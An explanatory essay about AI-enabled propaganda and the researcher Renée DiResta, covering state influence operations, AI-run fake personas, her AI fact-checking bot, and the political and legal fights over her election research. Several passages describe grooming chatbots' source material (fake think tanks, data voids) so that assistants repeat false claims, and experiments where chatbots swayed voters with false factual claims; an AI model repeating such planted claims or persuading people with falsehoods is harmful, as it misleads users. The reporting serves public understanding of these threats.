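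AI also helps with planning. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in mid-October that all three countries used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large campaigns, though it wasn't clear that they were using them on the midterms. Anthropic said it had disrupted Iran's use of its models (Bezhan, *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*). A planning document leaves no trace on social media, so outside researchers are unlikely to find this use unless the AI company tells them.

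DiResta calls progress in synthetic audio "really extraordinary" and worries that someone could release a fabricated recording just before an election. But she thinks text and false identities will matter more in the long run, because they change how people deal with one another.

### Running false identities

Researchers used to expose a fake account by finding its profile picture on someone else's Instagram page. Propagandists then switched to computer-generated faces, which at first had visible flaws. Newer image models can show the same invented person in many poses, or on holiday with invented children. DiResta calls the result an "immersive unreality". Language models can also answer people who reply to the account, which used to require staff.

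An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, could in principle run the whole account. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026) describes systems that adopt personas and mimic human behaviour, and treats them as already in use.

GoLaxy's documents describe something similar. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, the Vanderbilt University researchers who made them public, told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the company collects millions of data points a day from social media, builds psychological profiles and writes messages to suit them. It works hard on "resilient" personas that platforms won't catch. The files also contain pictures of members of the US Congress, though it is unclear what GoLaxy collected about them. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) says only that the company "seems to be" using generative AI for operations in Taiwan and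 Hong Kong.

A disgruntled employee leaked the files, and some of them look like sales material. They include claims of success in Hong Kong that nobody has confirmed. In Taiwan's 2024 election, the party that the Chinese campaign attacked still won, though Benson points out that it might have won by more without the campaign. DiResta read the documents as an admission that China was well behind Russia at getting people to respond.

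For a while, people could spot bots by the error messages they posted when a request broke a model's rules, which began "as a large language model". Then people started posting the phrase as a joke, and it became almost useless as a clue. DiResta was more worried that fewer people were looking for such accounts. Her group at Stanford used to compare findings with the platforms, and each side had evidence the other lacked. That cooperation had ended, some platforms had cut the teams that did the work, and X was charging $40,000 a month for data that had once been free.

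Detection continues, however. X took down a network of 200,000 accounts, according to Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). AI companies can also see what propagandists ask their models to do. In October 2026 OpenAI shut down an Iranian operation with seven fake Western journalists and a Russian one that ran a fake Latin American think tank, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). But AI companies can see this only when the models run on their own computers. Goldstein translated the GoLaxy files with a model on his own machine so that no company would see them, and a propagandist can do the same.

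### Persuading people

Goldstein also described an experiment in targeted persuasion. His team had a language model use people's LinkedIn profiles to write emails inviting them to present a paper somewhere far away, then followed up with phone calls in an AI-generated voice. Between 70% and 80% of recipients clicked. He didn't say how many people took part or how many would have clicked on an ordinary invitation. The experiment is good evidence that AI helps with fraud and espionage, but clicking on a flattering invitation is very different from changing a political opinion.

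In February 2026, DiResta co-hosted an interview for *Scaling Laws* with David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies misinformation (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026). They discussed experiments in which conversations with AI changed which candidate voters preferred. The effects were several times larger than those of traditional political ads. The chatbots persuaded people by making claims of fact, which worked even when they were false. Rand's research also found that a chatbot that argues from evidence can durably weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

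These findings are the strongest evidence for the view that AI makes propaganda more persuasive. They need careful interpretation because political ads are a weak benchmark. Allcott and colleagues found no measurable effect when they removed such ads from Facebook and Instagram. The experiments also start with a person who is already talking to the chatbot. A propagandist has to arrange that conversation first, and strangers on social media seldom stay for a long, reasoned argument.

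DiResta told Rozenshtein and colleagues that better technology had not brought propagandists the kind of success the Russians had between 2016 and 2018, when their accounts gathered hundreds of thousands of followers and news articles quoted them. She couldn't recall a Chinese network that had caused even one viral moment. Chinese operators reported to their superiors how many messages they had posted, but when her team examined such networks, it found that most of the accounts had never received a reply.

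### Supply or distribution

Those unanswered posts are the best argument against the fear of infinite disinformation. A campaign that already publishes more than anyone reads gains nothing from producing posts more easily. It still needs an audience that wants the story and someone that audience listens to. The Iranian network that OpenAI shut down was hardly limited by writing, since it had published nearly 100 articles and a language model could write that many in an afternoon.

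Legitimate campaigns also struggled to find a use for AI. In *AI's campaign influence*, the New York Times reporter Sheera Frenkel describes calling companies that had hoped to sell AI services in the 2024 election. One after another was disappointed, and she concluded that AI had played at most an administrative role. That was two years ago, and legitimate campaigns have to answer to voters, which gives them reasons for caution that covert operations don't have.

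DiResta shares most of this view, which follows from her own account of how influencers and crowds decide what spreads. She told Rozenshtein and colleagues that Russia had moved from inventing influential people to paying real ones, citing Tenet Media, a company that US prosecutors linked to secret Russian funding of right-wing influencers. Propagandists who pay real people with existing audiences don't have to build up fake personas.

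The Russian campaign Storm-1516 combines both approaches. It invents a story, plants it online and gets influencers to pass it to people inclined to believe it, who then repeat it without knowing where it came from. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (2026), a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, measured how well this worked. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who co-wrote it, explained the method to Jackson and Hendrix.

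The researchers followed 11 false stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had supposedly bought, including a yacht, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, and it is hard to tell that story without the word "Cartier". So the researchers could count the posts on X about Zelenskyy and those that also contained the keyword, then compare the weeks before and after the story appeared.

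The average share of posts with the keywords rose from almost zero to 7.5% in the first week, then fell to 1% in the second. The share of posts linking Zelenskyy with corruption in general, which the researchers identified using a language model, rose from 10% to about 17%. That increase roughly matches the false stories' own share, so the stories seem to have added to the talk of corruption without prompting much other discussion of it. Jackson and Hendrix say the stories also spread into Google searches.

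Linvill said any marketing company would celebrate such a result. It also avoids a problem DiResta raised a year earlier, that researchers can rarely trace what people say back to one campaign. But a count of posts containing "Cartier" includes those that mock or correct the story, and the study measured what people talked about, not what they believed. It also didn't compare stories made with AI to stories made without it. The method depends on influencers, and Russia could have used them in the same way before ChatGPT.

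### Reaching people through chatbots

DiResta argued to Facciani that AI would matter more if it could replace the influencer as well as the writer. As more people ask a chatbot instead of searching, propagandists have reason to target the "reference layer", the sources chatbots draw on, and she singles out Wikipedia. Whoever changes those sources can change what the chatbot tells users, who then see a confident answer instead of a stranger's post.

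On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting in the midterms began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers traced it to Storm-1516. In tests the next morning by the monitoring company NewsGuard, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim. Jessica Brandt describes these tests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

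The story was one day old and can't have been in the models' training data, so the tools must have picked it up from the web. Reporters had not yet published much that contradicted it, a gap researchers call a data void. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident rather than by targeting chatbots. Nobody has shown how many voters asked about Talarico during those hours, and the video had already reached a large audience.

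Other propagandists do target chatbots. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm set up while working for the Israeli government. It published more than 100 unsigned reports in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. Text published for this purpose may be useful to a propagandist even if no person reads it.

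GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested the weakness by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that mainstream news had hardly covered. In 128 answers from each model, Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites 70% of the time and Mistral 71%. The researchers chose data voids, subjects that lacked good sources, so the figures don't measure how often the models repeat such claims in ordinary answers.

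A little-known site also did well on elections, which are not an obscure subject. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes The Washington Post's tests of the Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. The figures show how often chatbots can cite one person's work, though a citation doesn't make an answer false.

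There is good evidence that outsiders can get material into chatbots' answers, but very little on how it affects readers. None of these cases involves Wikipedia, where volunteer editors can remove a bad source. DiResta also told Facciani that identity and belonging keep people inside bespoke realities, and that people who blame everything on algorithms miss this. By that reasoning, a chatbot's answer should influence people less than a community does, unless they choose the chatbot because their community trusts it.

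### A bot to check election rumours

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes DiResta's attempt that year to use AI against the rumours she studies. Her bot monitors X for requests to check posts about US elections, looks for evidence and drafts a Community Note. Several language models sort the requests and check each other's output. DiResta approves each note before it goes to the users who rate it. One note answered a false rumour that Talarico had entered a mental hospital.

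DiResta had expected the bot to explain things well and work fast enough to help overworked election officials. Finding the facts turned out to be harder, because many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often answer rumours on Facebook or X, where the bot can't easily read their replies. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official has already said in public. X sells access to its posts, so she would have to pay the company to correct falsehoods that other users earn money from posting.

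A chatbot checking a rumour about something that happened an hour ago may find no information on it. If the rumour is about a video of election workers, for example, somebody has to ask the workers what they were doing, and a chatbot can't do that. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA was in touch with local officials and published quick answers on a Rumor Control website. DiResta considers that site highly useful, and a chatbot with such a source would have much less trouble checking rumours.

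A correct note may never appear, because raters with different views have to agree that it is fair and accurate. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, a screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while it was updating the count, started a rumour that officials had rigged the vote against Spencer Pratt. DiResta counted about fifty proposed notes correcting the rumour, none of which appeared. This is a problem for the "bridging" designs she recommended in 2024, which depend on the same kind of agreement and so may work worst on the partisan claims that most need correcting.

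The raters stop some mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review found that they judged AI-written notes helpful about as often as notes by people, but that quality varied from bot to bot. One bot wrote that Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, apparently because it lacked information about his second term, and the raters kept the note off the site.

Bots now write a large share of the notes that raters see on X. Eight bots write 50% of notes, according to a headline in Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. DiResta found that X runs the six AI notewriters that dominate the system, while its owner, Elon Musk, frequently amplifies election conspiracy theories.

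## How listeners, hosts and critics responded

Miessler (2019), in *The Insane Reaction to Renée DiResta on the Joe Rogan Podcast*, reported that almost every YouTube comment on Rogan's 2019 episode with DiResta treated her as a villain. Miessler, who has a military background and had read about Russian campaigns for years, found the conversation measured and the reaction baffling. He guessed that conservatives rejected the evidence because they would otherwise have to worry about Russia, and perhaps about Trump's dealings with it, instead of Hillary Clinton's emails. His other guess was that trolls had written the comments. A day later he added a friend's view that newspapers were using Russia to shift blame and distract from the harm the far left was doing.

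Miessler had a screenshot of the comments but no count of them, and people who comment on YouTube are not a representative sample of listeners. DiResta's own "asymmetry of passion" would predict a comment page like this one, since angry listeners are more likely to comment than those who enjoyed the episode. There is also no evidence for the theory about trolls.

The friend had a point about motive, because a losing party has good reason to blame foreigners. But DiResta had not claimed that the campaign swung the election, and the fake accounts existed no matter who found the story useful.

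### The Alabama election

Critics had a stronger case when they pointed to the record of New Knowledge, her employer at the time. In December 2017 the Democrat Doug Jones beat the Republican Roy Moore in a special Senate election in Alabama by fewer than 22,000 votes. Public's *Why Renee DiResta Leads The Censorship Industry*, a 2023 article by the journalist Michael Shellenberger, reports that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, gave $750,000 to a consultancy called American Engagement Technologies, and that $100,000 of it went to New Knowledge.

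New Knowledge described what it did in a memo dated 15 December. It ran a "false flag" operation in which Twitter accounts that looked Russian followed Moore, and reporters then wrote that he had Russian followers. It also promoted write-in candidates to split the Republican vote and tried to keep committed Republicans at home. In the memo, New Knowledge claimed that these efforts had won Jones the election.

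The charge of hypocrisy fits New Knowledge well, since the company explained to the Senate how Russians had posed as Americans after it had itself posed as Russians. DiResta's part was smaller, by her account. She told The Washington Post that she had helped AET get Hoffman's backing and taken a seat on its board, and that she cut ties when she became concerned about how opaque the project was. She joined New Knowledge in January 2018, after the election. Shellenberger calls her "intimately involved" with both organisations, but his account of the affair includes no evidence that she planned or knew about the fake accounts.

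He reasonably asks why DiResta went to work for the firm if she disliked what it had done. The statement he quotes from her doesn't answer that question.

The memo's claim that spending $100,000 elected a senator deserves the same suspicion as the claim that Russian Facebook posts elected a president in 2016, and it rests on the word of the people who spent the money.

New Knowledge also helped with Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that claimed to track Russian influence on Twitter. Yoel Roth, who worked on moderation at Twitter, complained internally that almost any conclusion drawn from it would amount to calling conservative conversations Russian. His criticism of the field is more useful than most that followed because it concerns method. Researchers who mislabel real people as foreign agents add to the suspicion that DiResta said the Russians benefited from.

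### From podcast guest to suspect

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he gave several journalists access to internal documents, which they published as the "Twitter Files". One of them, Michael Shellenberger, wrote to DiResta on 30 December to ask about content moderation. They kept in touch for two months and appeared together on Sam Harris' podcast. In *My Interview with Michael Shellenberger*, DiResta told him that some of the files were interesting but that telling a story through screenshots made it "pretty easy to cherry-pick".

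On 2 March 2023 Matt Taibbi, another of the journalists, was answering questions in a live audio discussion on Twitter when Mike Benz joined. Benz had worked at the State Department from November 2020 until the end of Trump's first term, and now ran a website, the Foundation for Freedom Online. *Matt Taibbi and Mike Benz* (DiResta, 2026) includes a transcript of their exchange. Benz told Taibbi that he had "all of the missing pieces of the puzzle". He then called DiResta "essentially a government actor" and said the Department of Homeland Security had "deputized" her to censor the 2020 election. Taibbi said Benz could be invaluable to his project.

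A week later, Taibbi and Shellenberger testified before a House subcommittee about a "censorship-industrial complex" of agencies, universities and companies. Shellenberger's 68-page written testimony mentioned DiResta 45 times, by her count. He later credited Benz with turning his attention from censorship by platforms to censorship by government. That November, Shellenberger (2023) told the subcommittee that the network's law-breaking was worse than he had realised.

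Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026) reported that a video of Taibbi's testimony drew 4.3 million views and Shellenberger's post of his own testimony drew 2.7 million. The reporters found nearly 30,000 tweets about the "censorship industry" or "censorship-industrial complex" since 2011, with a clear peak that March. Of the 13,475 accounts that posted them, 71% did so only once, while Benz did so more than 440 times. DiResta and Lotan had found the same lopsided pattern among anti-vaccine activists.

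In the Public article, published that spring, Shellenberger wrote that DiResta had made the case for "government-led and government-funded censorship" in print and on podcasts, including Rogan's and Harris'. He does not quote from either show where he names them. On Rogan's show, she had argued that platforms should act against fake identities and coordination rather than opinions.

DiResta's policy proposals gave Shellenberger stronger grounds for criticism. In 2018 she recommended to the Senate "legislation that defines and criminalizes foreign propaganda", and in 2021 she proposed a federal "Center of Excellence" to work with platforms and academics on emerging rumours. People who oppose government involvement in such questions can reasonably object to both. But Shellenberger also wrote that Homeland Security acted on her 2021 proposal when it announced a Disinformation Governance Board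 in April 2022, and his only evidence is that the announcement came after the proposal. The board never met, and its head, Nina Jankowicz, resigned after three weeks of threats and abuse.

Shellenberger told the story on Rogan's show in 2023. DiResta replied in a post, *Fiction vs Reality*, and published their messages with it. By her account, Shellenberger told Rogan that she had censored both men and Shellenberger's book, called her a snob, and speculated about whether she was a good mother.

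Shellenberger returned to Rogan's show shortly before the 2024 election, and Benz appeared soon after it. In the machine-made transcripts, Speak's *#2211* and Speak's *#2237*, neither man names DiResta in the first 15 minutes. Shellenberger begins with Brazil's ban on X. Benz tells a story that runs from Ukraine in 2014 through NATO to an American "Ministry of Truth". Rogan greets Benz with "I wish what he's saying isn't true, but I know it is". Rogan had accepted DiResta's account about as readily five years earlier. He is an agreeable host, so his agreement is poor evidence for either account.

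### The CIA fellowship

The claim that DiResta worked for the CIA came from a video in which Alex Stamos, her supervisor at Stanford, introduced her as having worked there. Benz found the video and Taibbi passed it on. The Telegram channel The Twitter Files reposted a thread that called her the "public face" of the complex, with a clip labelled "CIA Renee".

DiResta says she held an undergraduate fellowship at the agency that ended in 2004, two years before Twitter existed, and has had no connection with it since. Shellenberger accepts that she was a student but objects that she left the fellowship off her LinkedIn profile. He adds that "nobody ever retires from the intelligence community", which he concedes is an exaggeration. She did omit the fellowship, though plenty of people leave student jobs off their profiles. His remark about retirement can't be tested, because no denial could count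 as evidence against it.

DiResta also wrote that Shellenberger never asked her about the charge, but Public printed four questions about the CIA that he said he had emailed her on 13 October. That date is hard to reconcile with her account, in which he first contacted her on 30 December 2022, a few months before the article appeared. If he sent the questions after the hearing, she was right that he had presented the charge as fact before asking her about it.

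### Twenty-two million tweets

This charge concerns the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), which the Stanford Internet Observatory ran in 2020 with the University of Washington, the analysis company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The EIP tracked rumours about voting. Its analysts, most of them Stanford undergraduates, opened a ticket for each rumour in Jira, a project-management program. Election officials, civil-society groups and a State Department office could send tips. The analysts sometimes reported posts that seemed to break a platform's rules.

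Benz told Taibbi that the "EIP censored 22 million tweets" according to its own final report. A minute later he said the EIP had "labeled" them misinformation, and then that the total damage was hundreds of millions of posts. The report does contain a figure of 21,897,364, but it is a count of tweets the researchers found after the election, when they searched a database of old tweets to see how widely the biggest rumours had spread. According to DiResta's *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* (2026), the rumour about Dominion voting machines accounted for more than 7.1 million tweets, "Stop the Steal" for 2.9 million and "Sharpiegate", the rumour that marker pens spoiled ballots, for 822,477.

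The work during the election was far smaller. The EIP handled 639 tickets within its scope. Of the roughly 4,000 links it reported, platforms removed about 520 and left most of the others alone. Removing one link can affect more than one tweet, but the total would be nowhere near 22 million. These figures come from the EIP itself, but the House committee obtained the tickets by subpoena and published them in November 2023, so her opponents have had three years to look for evidence of a larger number.

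DiResta's replies aren't always exact either. She called the statistic "fabricated", but the number is real and only the claim about it is false. She also wrote that it had "ballooned" into hundreds of millions by the time Shellenberger spoke to Rogan, but the transcript she later published shows Benz used the larger figure from the start.

She stresses that platforms mostly removed phishing and fake official accounts. But Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* quotes a court that examined the tickets and noted that, on some of them, the researchers had recommended removing political posts from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing news site. The defendants conceded that platforms sometimes acted after hearing from the EIP, though the companies made the decisions.

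Benz also claimed that the Biden administration gave DiResta's laboratory $3 million as a reward. DiResta says the money, a National Science Foundation grant, came after the election and Covid projects had ended, and that no government money paid for either. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalls that the laboratory also exposed covert accounts run by contractors linked to the Pentagon, which is evidence against the view that it was an instrument of the state.

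### The charge about AI

In the same conversation, Benz said that AI powered the new censorship, because language-processing software can catch posts before they spread. He told Rogan that the Pentagon had put hundreds of millions of dollars into programs that learned how supporters of the Islamic State write, and that officials later turned the effort against populists.

In both places he was describing a whole industry, and critics who say DiResta ran an AI censorship system are claiming much more than he did. The work of undergraduates typing up tickets was close to the opposite of what he described. DiResta did say in 2023 that she hoped language models would make moderation less crude, but the platforms, not DiResta, would have used them.

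### Critics who allege no plot

Much can be said against DiResta's views without any of this, as Nico Perrino of FIRE showed in their 2024 debate.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as censorship. DiResta says Shellenberger uses the word for any moderation of legal content, even adding a label, while she considers a label more speech. By his definition, platforms censored about 35% of the links the EIP reported, or roughly 1,400. That is enough to support a serious argument about principle, but far too few to support the claim that censorship decided the election.

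Critics also allege bias, and in a later article Public claimed that the observatory and Twitter had acted against Republicans but not against Democrats who made equivalent claims of election fraud. DiResta replies that the EIP invited both national party committees to send tips, and that most of the false claims that year came from the president and people around him. She may well be right, but that explains only why there were more Republican posts. To settle the question, someone would have to compare similar posts from both parties and see which ones the analysts reported.

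The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had built programmes to flag posts and then in effect outsourced the work to third parties. No court has found that the EIP coerced a platform. Still, a group that takes tips from officials and reports posts to companies is in an awkward position, even when its members like the president.

### Friendly hosts

Other hosts took her side. Conspirituality's *The Truth Wars* presented her as someone whose career had become "evidence" against her, and the podcast returned to the subject in *The Right's Fantasy Super-Villain*. In 2024 Techdirt's *The People Who Turn Lies Into Reality* introduced her as a central figure in other people's "fever-dream conspiracy theories". The episode's web page drew two comments, one of which blamed capitalism for disinformation and recommended communism, so comments on friendly shows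 aren't a representative sample of listeners' views either.

By then the interviews were as much about her as about her area of expertise. On the Niskanen Center's podcast she explained the attacks as a "gigantic ref-working campaign", meaning that politicians complain of bias so that platforms will go easier on them. That motive is plausible for some politicians, but it doesn't apply to listeners who had a post removed during the pandemic and wanted to know why. Type Investigations, which is scathing about Benz, accepts that platforms sometimes went too far.

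### In court

On 4 July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, barred much of the government from contact with social media companies, in the case that became Murthy v. Missouri. He wrote that the case arguably involved the most massive attack on free speech in American history. He also attributed to DiResta a statement that the EIP was designed to "get around unclear legal authorities", which she says she never made. An appeals court narrowed the order, dropping the State Department and the Stanford observatory.

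In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing. People who sue must show an injury they can trace to the defendant, and these plaintiffs hadn't shown that officials, rather than platforms applying their own rules, caused what happened to their posts. The Court did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment. DiResta writes in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026) that the allegations "weren't true", and she cites the Court's criticism of the lower court's "clearly erroneous" findings. Some of those findings were wrong, but a ruling on standing doesn't establish that everyone accused did nothing wrong.

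America First Legal, founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, had sued the researchers themselves in May 2023 on behalf of Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against Covid measures, and Jim Hoft, the founder of The Gateway Pundit. The case, Hines v. Stamos, also came before Doughty, who let the plaintiffs demand documents and testimony. Hines appeared in a single ticket, which an outsider had submitted and an analyst had marked out of scope. Hoft's site appeared in 19. In one, Facebook had labelled the post hours before the researchers reported it. Nothing connected the researchers with Twitter's suspension of Hoft in February 2021.

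Doughty dismissed the suit on 1 July 2026. He agreed with the defendants that there was no factual basis to conclude they had coerced any platform to censor the plaintiffs. The finding concerns two people's posts, but Doughty had been very receptive to the theory, and he ruled after the search for evidence that the plaintiffs had asked for. He first dismissed the case for good and then, without explanation, issued a second order that allows the plaintiffs to file again.

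Techdirt argues that the suit should have been dismissed immediately because private researchers have the right to tell a company that a post breaks its rules, even if the company always agrees. If so, the years of litigation restricted the researchers' speech more clearly than their reports restricted anyone else's.

Other cases have ended without resolving much. Bloomberg Law's *Conservative Radio Host Ends Suit Against Stanford, Meta, TikTok* (2026) reports that the radio host Wayne Allyn Root dropped a suit accusing platforms of colluding with Stanford, but he too may sue again. A court dismissed a similar case about Covid posts, Dressen v. Flaherty, partly because the alleged contacts between officials and platforms were in the past. Goldman questions that reasoning in *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)*, arguing that victims of a real pressure campaign ought to have some remedy.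 The Trump administration settled a suit by The Daily Wire against the State Department.

DiResta left Stanford in June 2024, and she says she lost the job because of the attacks. Stanford spent millions on the legal defence but, by her account, closed the observatory because of the combined pressure from lawsuits, subpoenas and politics. Between 2019 and 2024, the observatory had published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and of accounts removed by platforms. One of the last large analyses covered six Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at the 2022 midterms. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 received no likes, and publishing such results is a good way to calm people's fears about foreign bots.

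### The State Department documents

The government had meanwhile adopted the theory. In April 2025 the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center (GEC), the office that had tracked foreign propaganda and sent tips to the EIP. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Benz in a video interview that he had ended "government-sponsored censorship", and promised to publish files that would prove it. In a letter released by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2025), senators warned him against releasing a "cherry-picked" selection.

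Under Secretary Sarah Rogers published the files in a thread on 21 August 2026. She had first tried to leak them to Jennica Pounds, who posts as DataRepublican, but Pounds exposed the attempt and later called the documents "nothingburgers". Rogers wrote that the EIP had "functioned as a government censorship-by-proxy operation" with the GEC "heavily involved". In *Government By and For the Trolls*, Jankowicz (2026), another target of the thread, called it a smear campaign by the government against its own citizens.

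DiResta answered that Congress had published the GEC's tickets in 2023. Of the 15 tickets, 13 named a foreign state outlet or proxy such as RT or Sputnik. The EIP raised nine with platforms and did not pursue the other six. She says none included a request to remove content.

Rogers based much of her case on one ticket about leaked video calls in which left-wing activists and federal employees discussed what to do after the election. Right-wing media said the callers were planning a coup. The GEC analyst who sent the ticket wrote that possible links to Americans prevented further investigation, but that foreign outlets were likely to pick up the story. Three days later the analyst reported that Sputnik had. Rogers has some basis for saying that an office with a foreign mandate should have left the calls alone. But she also cited the 475,581 tweets about them that the EIP "tracked", and that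 figure comes from the same after-the-fact count of rumours as the 22 million.

On 26 August a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to study foreign propaganda, investigate coordinated influence campaigns and map networks of bots.
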